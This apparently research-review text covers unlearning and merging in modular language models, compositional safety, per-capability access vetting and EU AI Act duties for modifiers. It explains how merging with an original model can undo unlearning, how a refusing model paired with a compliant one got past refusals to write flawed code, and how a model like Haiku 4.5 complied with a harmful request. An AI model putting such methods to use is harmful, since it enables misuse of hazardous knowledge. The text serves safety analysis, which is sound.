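Here P stands for the removal. When the donor without refusals was merged into Qwen, the removal lowered the failure rate from 46% to 18%, about the level of the original assistant, and left the mathematics score at 80%. But this was close to a best case, because the donor had lost its refusals by the same method as the copy used to find the directions. Another donor had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. Merging it in raised the failure rate from 20% to 47%, and the removal lowered it only to 45%. That donor's vector had almost no overlap with the refusal directions, so low overlap doesn't prove that a donor is harmless.

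### Unlearning as subtraction

A developer who wants to subtract virology from a merged model may not have a separate virology vector. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, estimate the vector from the finished model instead. For each layer, they look for a change that

- accounts for what training did along the directions that are active on the unwanted data,
- avoids the directions that are active on the data to be kept, and
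- is as small as possible.

The method subtracts this change from the weights without further training on either dataset. It worked well for removing whole classes from image classifiers, and a preliminary test extended it to a language model with 3 billion parameters.

Developers can also use the method to predict when a removal will go badly, by measuring how much the two sets of directions overlap. At the extreme, a random sample of training records has no directions of its own, and Tang and colleagues conclude that subtraction can't remove it. Virology is an intermediate case, since it presumably shares many of its directions with cell biology and medicine.

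### Are merged removals independent?

A developer who receives many removal requests could train a separate unlearning adapter for each one and merge them. If the removals were independent, leaving out one adapter would restore exactly what that adapter had removed. The developer could then set a model's capability profile by choosing which adapters to merge, much as GRAM does with modules.

*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that read both images and text. The main test data are medical reports and employment contracts for invented people, with seven people in each removal request. The researchers trained one adapter for each request, always starting from the same original model. For each request, they then merged all the other adapters and asked the merged model about the people that the omitted adapter was meant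 to remove.

The model often recovered only a little of its knowledge about those people, because adapters trained to remove knowledge about other people had suppressed it too. In the running example, a laboratory that gets a model without the virology removal might find that the cybersecurity removal still suppresses some of the model's knowledge of virology.

Part of this spillover may come from the test data. The invented people all have the same kinds of documents, and the questions about them follow the same patterns. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning can suppress a question-and-answer pattern more than the facts themselves, and an adapter that does this would affect everyone in the data. Consistent with this explanation, the adapters overlapped 6.6 times as much in the directions they write to as in the directions they read from, so they seem to make similar changes in response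 to different inputs. Removals of less similar subjects might interact less.

The adapters also interfered with one another. Wang and colleagues' merging method, MCU, keeps each adapter's strongest directions, limits the few coordinates that would dominate the merge, and adjusts directions that would cancel out. After 50 requests, accuracy on questions about images was as follows:

| Model | Version | People to forget | People to keep |
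|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Original | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| | Task-vector merge | 42.8 | 76.5 |
| | MCU | 31.4 | 85.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Original | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| | Task-vector merge | 45.6 | 35.2 |
| | MCU | 25.3 | 67.4 |

The ordinary merge reduced LLaVA's accuracy more on the people it should have remembered than on those it should have forgotten. MCU did much better on both LLaVA and Qwen, and leaving out an adapter then restored more of what that adapter had removed. MCU still lowered accuracy on questions about text, where Qwen's accuracy on the people it should have remembered fell from 95.2% to 70.6%. These scores don't measure whether a little further training would restore the models' knowledge of the forgotten people.

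Other studies found that removals can survive being merged with one another. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) merged three image classifiers that had each forgotten one class (ships, aeroplanes or cats). The merged model had forgotten all three, but it was also worse at most other classes. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry, merged two unlearned language models with complementary strengths to balance forgetting against keeping the knowledge that should remain.

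An older method avoids the halving that comes with averaging. *Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (2023) fits one new layer W that imitates each unlearned layer Wᵢ on the data Xᵢ that it was trained to forget, by minimising

Σ ‖WᵀXᵢ − WᵢᵀXᵢ‖²

Each removal can then keep most of its effect on its own data, provided that the removals don't demand conflicting outputs for similar inputs.

### Merging with a model that still knows

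In all of these merges, every parent had unlearned something. The more worrying case is a merge between an unlearned model and a relative that never unlearned anything, such as the original model or somebody's fine-tuned version of it. If unlearning added a change u to the original weights, the average of the unlearned model and the original is

½(θ + u) + ½θ = θ + ½u

If unlearning changes a model's weights by u, averaging them equally with the original model's weights leaves ½u, so the merge removes half of the unlearning update without any training or hazardous text. Averaging with another model fine-tuned from the same original also leaves ½u, plus half of that model's fine-tuning update.

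The arithmetic can't establish whether half of u is enough to keep the knowledge hidden. Mixtures in Hu and colleagues' study lost most of their measured safety after a 10% change, while refusals in Choudhary and colleagues' study survived a halving. Either outcome is therefore possible, and the result could depend on the unlearning method.

No published experiment seems to have merged an unlearned language model with a related model that still has the knowledge and then tested for that knowledge on WMDP or a similar benchmark. The nearest test is in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which mixed an image classifier, in varying proportions, with a version of itself made to unlearn a random 10% of the training images. None of the mixtures was an effective unlearned model, and the best result always came from the fully unlearned version. This suggests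 that mixing in the original weakens unlearning, but making a small classifier forget random images is very different from making a language model forget virology.

There is also indirect evidence that merging could undo unlearning. *Model Merging* describes a common practice of merging a fine-tuned model with its base to recover general skills that fine-tuning damaged. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning that deliberately damages a skill, so the same merge could plausibly recover it. Fine-tuning on ordinary web pages restored the biology score of a model unlearned with RMU, which also suggests that suppressed knowledge is easy to restore.

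If merging does restore unlearned knowledge, the risk depends on whether a suitable related model is available to merge with. When a developer publishes a model and later replaces it with an unlearned version, anyone who downloaded the original can merge the two. Publishing only the unlearned version avoids this. A model trained on filtered data should be safer still, because it comes from its own pretraining run, and averaging the weights of models from separate runs generally fails.

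The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could mix an open model with its RMU-unlearned version in about ten different proportions, measure WMDP and MMLU scores for each mix, and repeat this with an ordinary fine-tuned relative in place of the original model. Hu and colleagues note that the merging itself doesn't need a GPU.

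## Can parts that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Keeping modules separate avoids the interference that merging causes, but testing each module alone can't establish whether several will be safe when switched on together. The best figures on how often combinations go wrong come from add-ons for AI assistants, not from modules made of weights.

### The case for small parts

A jailbroken general model may help with anything it knows, but a model assembled for one customer can help only with what its core and active modules know, so a single failure does less damage. A developer can also test a virology module more strictly than a coding module, trace a fault to one module, and replace that module without retraining the rest, much as BAR's builders upgraded its code expert. Loading a module only for the jobs that need it also limits how long it can interact with other parts.

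*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes this case at length. It describes a future of Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems built for bounded tasks do the work that others expected from a single all-purpose agent. Engineers could test each service separately, reuse it in new systems, and limit what it learns. A service can't pass on information it doesn't have, even if nobody understands its internal workings, and it can infer only some of what it is missing. In Drexler's example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

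These arguments concern separate systems that exchange messages and apply only partly to blocks of neurons inside one network. Drexler expected specialised modules within a model to have soft boundaries. A module for chemistry textbooks does better if it can draw on mathematics, and engineers would divide the work for efficiency rather than to restrict any part. He also warned that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, but thought developers could learn to recognise and avoid those combinations.

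### Why safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version of this worry. A capability is anything a system can do, such as search for flights. A rule S → T means that a system with every capability in the set S also gains the capabilities in T. If S has more than one member, the rule is a conjunctive dependency, because the system needs all of them at once. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything a system can reach by starting with A and applying the rules until nothing new appears. Someone then chooses a set F of forbidden capabilities, and A counts as safe if

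cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

which means that the system can't reach anything forbidden.

The theorem states that two safe sets can form an unsafe set when combined. The proof needs only three capabilities, a, b and f, with f as the forbidden one, and the single rule {a, b} → f. Then

cl({a}) = {a}

cl({b}) = {b}

cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}

A system with only a is safe, and so is a system with only b, but a system with both can reach f.

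Spera's main example is a travel service in which booking a flight leads to an insurance quote, and booking a hotel leads to suggestions for local activities. A flight, a hotel and insurance together lead to a discounted package. Suppose a travel agency forbids offering the package because it has no licence to sell packages. Its flight assistant can book flights and quote insurance, and its hotel assistant can book hotels and suggest activities, so both pass inspection. If the agency combines them in one app, the app has everything it needs to offer the package, even though neither assistant had a fault that better testing of that assistant would have found.

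The result depends on the conjunctive rule. If every rule had a single prerequisite, anything the combined system could reach would follow from one starting capability through a chain of rules. The original system with that capability could have followed the same chain alone, so combining two safe systems would always produce a safe one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a general safety guarantee from component tests, but it doesn't show how often combinations fail. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain forbidden access by combining permissions. Spera also found conjunctive dependencies, where one step needs several others, as the travel package does, in 42.6% of 900 records of AI agents using several tools. Most such steps are harmless.

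The result also depends on a list of capabilities and rules that somebody has to write, and no one has such a list for a large language model.

A rule such as {a, b} → f holds only if a system with both a and b can combine them, and language models sometimes can't. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where the spouses lived. They made up these relationships so that the original model couldn't know them. When they combined the two adapters and asked where a person's spouse lived, accuracy stayed below 10%, even though they prompted the models to reason step by step. Their analysis of a simplified one-layer model suggests that this happens because adding the adapters blends the two separate answers, whereas the question requires the model to find the spouse first and then look up that person's home.

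This is only partly reassuring. A person could load the first adapter, ask who the spouse is, then load the second and ask where that spouse lives. GRAM's modules also work together better than adapters do, although Roland and colleagues measured performance on each subject separately, not on questions that combine two subjects.

Spera's model also assumes that gaining a capability never takes another away, so in the model, removing parts from a safe system always leaves it safe. This isn't true of a language model that gets some of its safety from one module, as BAR does from its safety expert.

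### A model that refuses and a model that complies

People can also combine models without changing their weights, by giving one model's output to another. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refused malicious requests with a weaker one that refused fewer of them but often couldn't complete them. They divided each task so that the capable model did a difficult part that was harmless in itself, and the weaker model did the rest.

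In one experiment, each of the 300 tasks was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers compared each pair of models with a single model attempting the whole task at once and with a single model doing both parts of the divided task. The second comparison shows whether dividing the task is enough without a second model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

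| Weaker model | Alone, whole task | Alone, divided task | Paired with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it nearly always refused. Pairing raised the success rate by about 40 points for Llama but only 6 for Mixtral, which was already fairly successful alone. Success also tended to rise with the ability of both models. The exact rates are uncertain because one language model wrote the tasks and another judged the answers. But the same judge scored every condition, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points. Current models are far more capable than these.

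In Spera's terms, the two prerequisites were ability and willingness, and each model supplied one. The capable model never produced anything malicious, so its safeguards did not fail, and stronger refusal training would have made little difference. Deleting knowledge might help more, because a model without its virology module should also be worse at the harmless virology questions that a divided task would rely on. It would be equally unhelpful to honest users who ask those questions.

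### How often do combinations fail?

*LoRango* (2026) shows that checking an image generator's adapters one at a time does not establish that a pair of them is safe. This means unsafe pairs can exist, but it does not establish how common they are among parts that people publish for ordinary use.

The closest measurement concerns agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to let an AI assistant do new things. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and recorded which of eight abilities each one had, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also listed ten risky combinations of abilities. An assistant that can both read files and send data could leak private documents, for example. They found 651 skills that had none of the ten combinations, which makes

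651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs.

In 22.25% of these pairs, the two skills together had at least one of the risky combinations.

That percentage overstates the real danger, because the software detected abilities by searching for patterns in text and code, and sometimes counted a mere mention as an ability. A person checked 200 of the flagged cases, with help from two language models. After weighting by how common each combination was, about 18% of the flagged cases were real risks. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that about 4% of all pairs are real risks. This estimate is rough because many pairs were flagged for several reasons, and the researchers had to assume that those reasons were right or wrong together.

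A 4% rate is low for a single pair, but risky pairs add up across a collection. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a user who installed ten of the 651 at random would have about two risky pairs on average.

A risky pair of skills gives an assistant the means to do harm, but whether it does harm also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same harmful request with the same pairs of skills, nine times each. Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole task every time, Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Opus 4.7 attempted only the first step in eight of the nine trials. In a control test, a risky pair did not make six models from other developers more willing to comply. They complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 11 with a risky pair and 12 with an unrelated pair.

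*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that harmless skills written by experts raised agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks by 8.7 percentage points, but also raised their rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 12.7 points. The two findings may be compatible, because the request in the control was simple enough for a model to attempt without any skills, whereas instructions that help an agent finish a harder task will also help it finish a harmful one.

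None of these rates applies directly to modules made of weights. A skill's function is written in readable text, and its abilities fit a short list. Nobody can yet count a virology module's risky pairings in the same way, because it has no such list.

### How many combinations are there to test?

Each optional module doubles the number of configurations, so four modules give 16 and twenty give 1,048,576. If one safety evaluation takes an hour, a developer can test all 16 configurations in less than a day, but testing every configuration of twenty modules would take about 120 years on one machine.

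Public adapters make the problem worse, because anyone can add another. A collection of 1,000 adapters contains

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

and about 166 million groups of three. Testing every pair isn't enough, since a rule such as {a, b, c} → f makes a group of three unsafe even though each pair within it is safe. Users can also load an adapter at different strengths, so each pair stands for a whole range of models.

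Testing a random sample of configurations can miss many unsafe ones. If a developer tests 3,000 random configurations of the twenty modules and none fails, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all configurations are unsafe. But with 1,048,576 possible configurations, about 1,000 could still be unsafe, and a malicious user would be looking for them.

A developer who knew more about how the modules interact could run far fewer tests. If no danger needed more than three modules, the developer would only have to test every group of up to three, which for twenty modules means 1,351 configurations, including the core alone. This also requires that adding further modules never makes a safe group unsafe in some new way. If capabilities only added up, as in Spera's model, the developer could test the largest configuration on offer and, if it passed, treat every smaller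 one as safe. Nobody has established either condition for language models, and BAR's safety scores are evidence that smaller configurations are not always safer.

### Restricting and testing combinations

A developer can avoid most of these tests by permitting only a few combinations. With twenty modules and five kinds of customer, the developer could offer five configurations and test each thoroughly. This works only while the developer controls which modules load. It also doesn't stop someone with access to two permitted configurations from passing text between them, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The developer should therefore also test what the configurations can do together, and five configurations make only ten pairs.

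For larger collections, software can check each proposed combination against a list of known unsafe ones. Spera proves that a combination is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. In the travel example, flight booking and hotel booking form such a set. The check is straightforward once someone has listed the minimal unsafe sets.

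Building the list is harder, because the number of minimal unsafe sets can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. Checking a single candidate set of k capabilities is easy, though, because it takes only one closure calculation for the whole set and one for each of the k subsets with one member missing. Spera classifies this check as computationally hard, which seems to be a mistake. Wang and colleagues built a checker for agent skills that takes less than a millisecond per installation, but it looks only for their ten combinations, and no such list can catch a danger that its makers didn't think of.

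Testing the assembled model can catch some of those dangers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its context of use, including the people and organisations around it, and that calling a component safe means little without that context. On this view, a developer who plans to offer virology and cybersecurity together should test them together, with the search tools the laboratory will have. Jones and colleagues add that developers need to repeat such tests for as long as a model is in use, because every newly released model creates new combinations.

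Modules save less work than intended when developers test whole configurations, because a module's test results no longer carry over to every model that includes it. Component tests are still useful for rejecting modules. If a virology module gives dangerous answers when it is the only one active, the developer can fix or discard it before testing any combinations. A module that passes still has to be tested in combination with others.

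Developers can also limit what the parts exchange. Wang and colleagues recommend isolating abilities from one another. For example, an assistant could run a file-reading skill where a network skill can't access the files. This follows Drexler's principle that a component can't pass on what it never received, and it works for separate programs because developers can close the channel between them.

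GRAM's modules and LoRA adapters have no separate channel of this kind, because they all change the same vectors passing through the network, and later layers use the combined result. The nearest equivalent would be to run two copies of the model, one with the virology module and one with the cybersecurity module, and screen the text that passes between them. That would take more computing power than a single copy with both modules, and it would hinder a biosecurity laboratory whose questions require both subjects at once.

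## Who controls the parts once a model is released?

A developer can limit users to tested combinations of modules only while it controls which modules load. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can make that choice. The developer in the running example can host the model and switch virology on for approved customers, publish the weights without the virology module, or publish all the weights.

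| | Hosted, switched per customer | Published without the module | Published whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the virology module | Approved customers | Anyone with a copy of it | Everyone |
| Who can add or merge parts | The developer, and customers of a fine-tuning service | Everyone | Everyone |
| What the developer can promise | Which modules run for which customer | What the file lacked at release, and how much retraining it withstood in tests | Only the contents of the file |
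| How the developer can correct a fault | For all customers at once | In new copies only | In new copies only |
| Whether it can withdraw virology | Yes | Only until the module leaks or someone trains a substitute | No |

Customers of the hosted model only exchange text with it. If the virology module turns out to give dangerous answers, the developer can switch it off for everyone, though customers keep the answers they already have. A fine-tuning service complicates this by letting customers add their own adapters. But the adapters stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can test them and refuse to run them alongside the virology module.

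If the developer publishes the model without the virology module, it keeps control of the module but loses control of the core. It can release a corrected core later, but it can't make anyone stop using the old one. Publishing the core first lets the developer decide later whether to add the module, which it can't take back once published.

When the developer publishes everything, the modular design doesn't protect the public from a malicious user, who can leave the virology module on. But it can still help honest companies. A shop that runs the model as a customer service assistant can delete the virology module from its own copy, and a jailbreak then can't reach whatever knowledge the module held.

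### Vetting users for each capability

AI companies already vet some users, but Roland and colleagues point out that these companies grant access to whole models, so a user gets either everything a model can do or a model that is weaker at every task. Removable modules like GRAM's would let a company grant access to one capability at a time. This applies the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions a task requires.

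*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how the vetting could work. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask in the same words which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and a safety system that sees only the conversation cannot reliably distinguish them. An attacker can also split a harmful request into a series of such questions. The vetting could use an identity check or a biosafety certificate, either of which is harder to fake than a cover story in the chat.

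In this scheme, the developer and outside experts sort sensitive content into categories and choose a check for each. Basic biology might need no check, while gene-editing protocols might require an identity check and viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. If the model starts to produce content the user isn't cleared for, the system refuses and explains which check would unlock it. When the category is uncertain, the system can log the exchange and put the answer through an extra safety review before the user sees it.

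The system also has to identify each answer's category. A separate classifier can do this, but developers often keep classifiers small for speed, and an attacker may find text that the main model can interpret and the classifier can't. Wybitul suggests expert modules instead. The model would activate its virology module only for answers that required virology, and an outside program would detect the activation and check the user's clearance. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would also lose the knowledge in it. Nardo counts this kind of monitoring as an advantage of gradient routing over data filtering.

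Wybitul presents this use of modules as entirely theoretical, and GRAM doesn't currently support it. GRAM has no router, so a switched-on module runs on every token, whether or not the text is about viruses. The alarm would also miss any virology the core had learned, and GRAM's core usually learns some.

GRAM's own form of access control is simpler, since the developer sets the switches for each customer. The developer must still decide whether approved laboratories and the public share hardware. One server could in principle process requests from both together, with different switches for each. The virology module would then be in the memory of machines that serve the public, and a bug in the permission check could turn it on for the wrong person. Separate machines for approved laboratories would be safer, but they would sit idle whenever the laboratories had little work.

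### Guarding the withheld module

Withholding a module protects the public only as long as nobody steals it. Each module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters and takes up about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. If modules stayed the same fraction of the model's size, a module for a trillion-parameter model would take up about 120 gigabytes, which would still fit on a portable drive.

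A stolen module is of little use without the core it was trained with, so a thief needs to steal both unless the developer has published the core. Publishing a reduced model therefore makes the withheld module a more attractive target, and the developer should guard that module about as carefully as the weights of the full model. Giving a laboratory access to the module through a hosted service is safer than sending a file.

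### Practical objections

Vetting establishes who users are but not what they intend. Wybitul accepts that identity checks, which cost less than $2 per user, would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. Requiring the stricter certificates could exclude legitimate researchers, because they aren't available in every country. Wybitul proposes working with regional authorities and approving some users by hand in the meantime. Linking users' real names to their questions also risks surveillance and leaks, which privacy-preserving logs could reduce but not eliminate.

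To gauge the inconvenience, Wybitul considers a badly calibrated system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. This would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries, based on Anthropic's usage data, while one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The average is reassuring for a developer, but the inconvenience would be uneven, and a microbiology student might face the check on most questions. The case for verification is stronger for questions that models already refuse, because there it only gives users an alternative to refusal, provided that the checks are strict enough to keep attackers out.

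Some legitimate users will lose knowledge that is merely close to the hazardous subject, as medical students would with REX's reduced version of Qwen3.5. Wybitul proposes dividing subjects more finely. Work with a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating special equipment, and experts could rate the risk of each kind of knowledge separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists precursors as well as finished weapons. But some harmful uses may depend entirely on knowledge that harmless work also needs.

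Finer categories would also need more modules. In the children's story experiments, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. The compute ratio for general stories stayed at around 0.88, and removal became only slightly less effective. But story topics such as aliens are much easier to tell apart than the steps of growing a virus, and twenty modules already allow more than a million configurations.

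Roland and colleagues themselves warn that GRAM could be difficult to implement in production and add a lot of complexity. They also leave instruction fine-tuning, which a commercial assistant would need, to future work. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not applied GRAM to any production model and was not sure it ever would. No other developer is known to sell access to a model by switching such modules for each customer. The closest case is Safin-1.5, a Shanghai AI Laboratory model with removable experts, which has only two capability profiles.

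### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Once other people can change a model, someone has to be responsible for the result. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider also has to assess and reduce that risk.

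The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is

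compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

If a modifier can't learn or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold for the modification is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A modifier who exceeds the threshold usually has to document only the modification and its training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new model and has to notify the Commission.

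The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come close to the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used 305 million tokens of biology papers. A third of those models' pretraining would be about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many. Someone could therefore use far more compute than that attack did to teach an open model virology and still be well below the threshold.

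According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, though Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the treatment of modifiers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, newer answers from the Commission's AI Office also link responsibility to how much a model has been modified and who has operational control over the result.

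### What the threshold means for merging

Merging takes almost no compute. If a 10-billion-parameter model took 9 × 10²³ operations to train, the threshold would be 3 × 10²³. Averaging it with another model of the same size takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, one ten-trillionth of the threshold, and none of those operations are training. On this reading, a person who only merges models would never become a provider under the compute test.

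The Commission mentions merging in an annex on estimating compute. When a model combines existing weights, its cumulative training compute includes the compute used to train those weights. This total helps determine whether a model has systemic risk, so a merge of two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each could pass the 10²⁵ threshold. It is less clear whether the donor model's training also counts as compute "used for the modification".

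Even if the compute used to fine-tune the donor models counts towards the modification, most merges would stay below the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. The models people merge usually share a base, and it would make little sense to count the base's pretraining again. If a donor's fine-tuning took 1% as much compute as the original model, the modification would count as 1%. A merge with four donors that each took 10% would count as 40% and pass the threshold, but only if donor compute is included.

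Compute is a poor guide to how much a merge changes a model's safety. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, merging in a donor model that doesn't refuse harmful requests could triple an assistant's failure rate on harmful prompts. The Commission's underlying test is whether there is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the compute figure is only indicative. A regulator could therefore argue that whoever performs such a merge becomes a provider. But under the FAQ's more rigid wording, modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

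If the modifier doesn't count as the provider, the original developer may. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible for modifications below the threshold, even those made by others, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name or trademark. That exception could cover many merged models, but it is in tension with the FAQ's statement that most modifiers won't become providers. The general rule is also hard to apply to a merge of two developers' models, because there is no single original provider. A hobbyist who uploads a merged model may fall outside these duties, because the Act's definition of placing a model on the market requires commercial activity.

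There is a reasonable case for leaving some responsibility with the original developer. The Commission shifts duties to those who make large modifications partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how these will affect systemic risk. But published experiments have shown for years that cheap fine-tuning and merging can weaken refusals, so a developer can foresee this and test for it before publishing a model. It can't inspect or repair every merged model that other people make, though.

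Deleting a hazardous module won't necessarily reduce the developer's own duties. The Commission does not exempt a highly capable model from the systemic-risk category on the basis of safeguards, though they can count towards the required risk reduction. A developer would probably have to present the deletion as a safeguard, because a model without its virology module would keep most of its general capabilities.

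### Enforcement and licences

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model. A recall can end all access to a hosted model. It can also remove the official download of an open-weight model, but copies on other people's machines will keep working.

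A developer might try to keep some control over a published virology module through its licence. The European Commission lets open-source developers verify who downloads a model and restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. But a licence doesn't count as open source under the EU AI Act if it forbids people to redistribute the model or its components, so a verified laboratory could pass the module to someone the developer never checked.

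The developer could use a stricter licence and give up the open-source exemptions, which waive some documentation duties and, for non-EU companies, the duty to appoint an EU representative. Taking on these duties is a small burden compared with the benefit of keeping a hazardous module from circulating legally, and models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemptions anyway. However, a licence won't deter someone who already intends to break the law.

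### Testing before release and duties along the supply chain

Because a developer can't recall open weights, it should attack its own model before publishing it. For an ordinary model, this means trying to remove the refusals and publishing the results. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, the developer could limit the release or cancel it. For a modular model, the developer should also retrain the reduced version on the removed subject, merge it with related models that still have the knowledge, and check what a leaked module would restore. The developer should run these tests on the exact weights it plans to publish, because REX's results varied greatly with the stage at which fine-tuning took place.

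Some duties could fall on the companies between the developer and the user. Sites that host model files could require uploaders to name the models they merged, so that people can trace a known problem in one model to the models built from it. Inference providers, which run open models on their own hardware for paying customers, could check who is making large-scale use of models that don't refuse harmful requests. Many users depend on these providers for the biggest open models, which need more hardware than most individuals have. A provider can cut off a user's access, which the original developer can no longer do, but it has no control over small models that people run on their own laptops.
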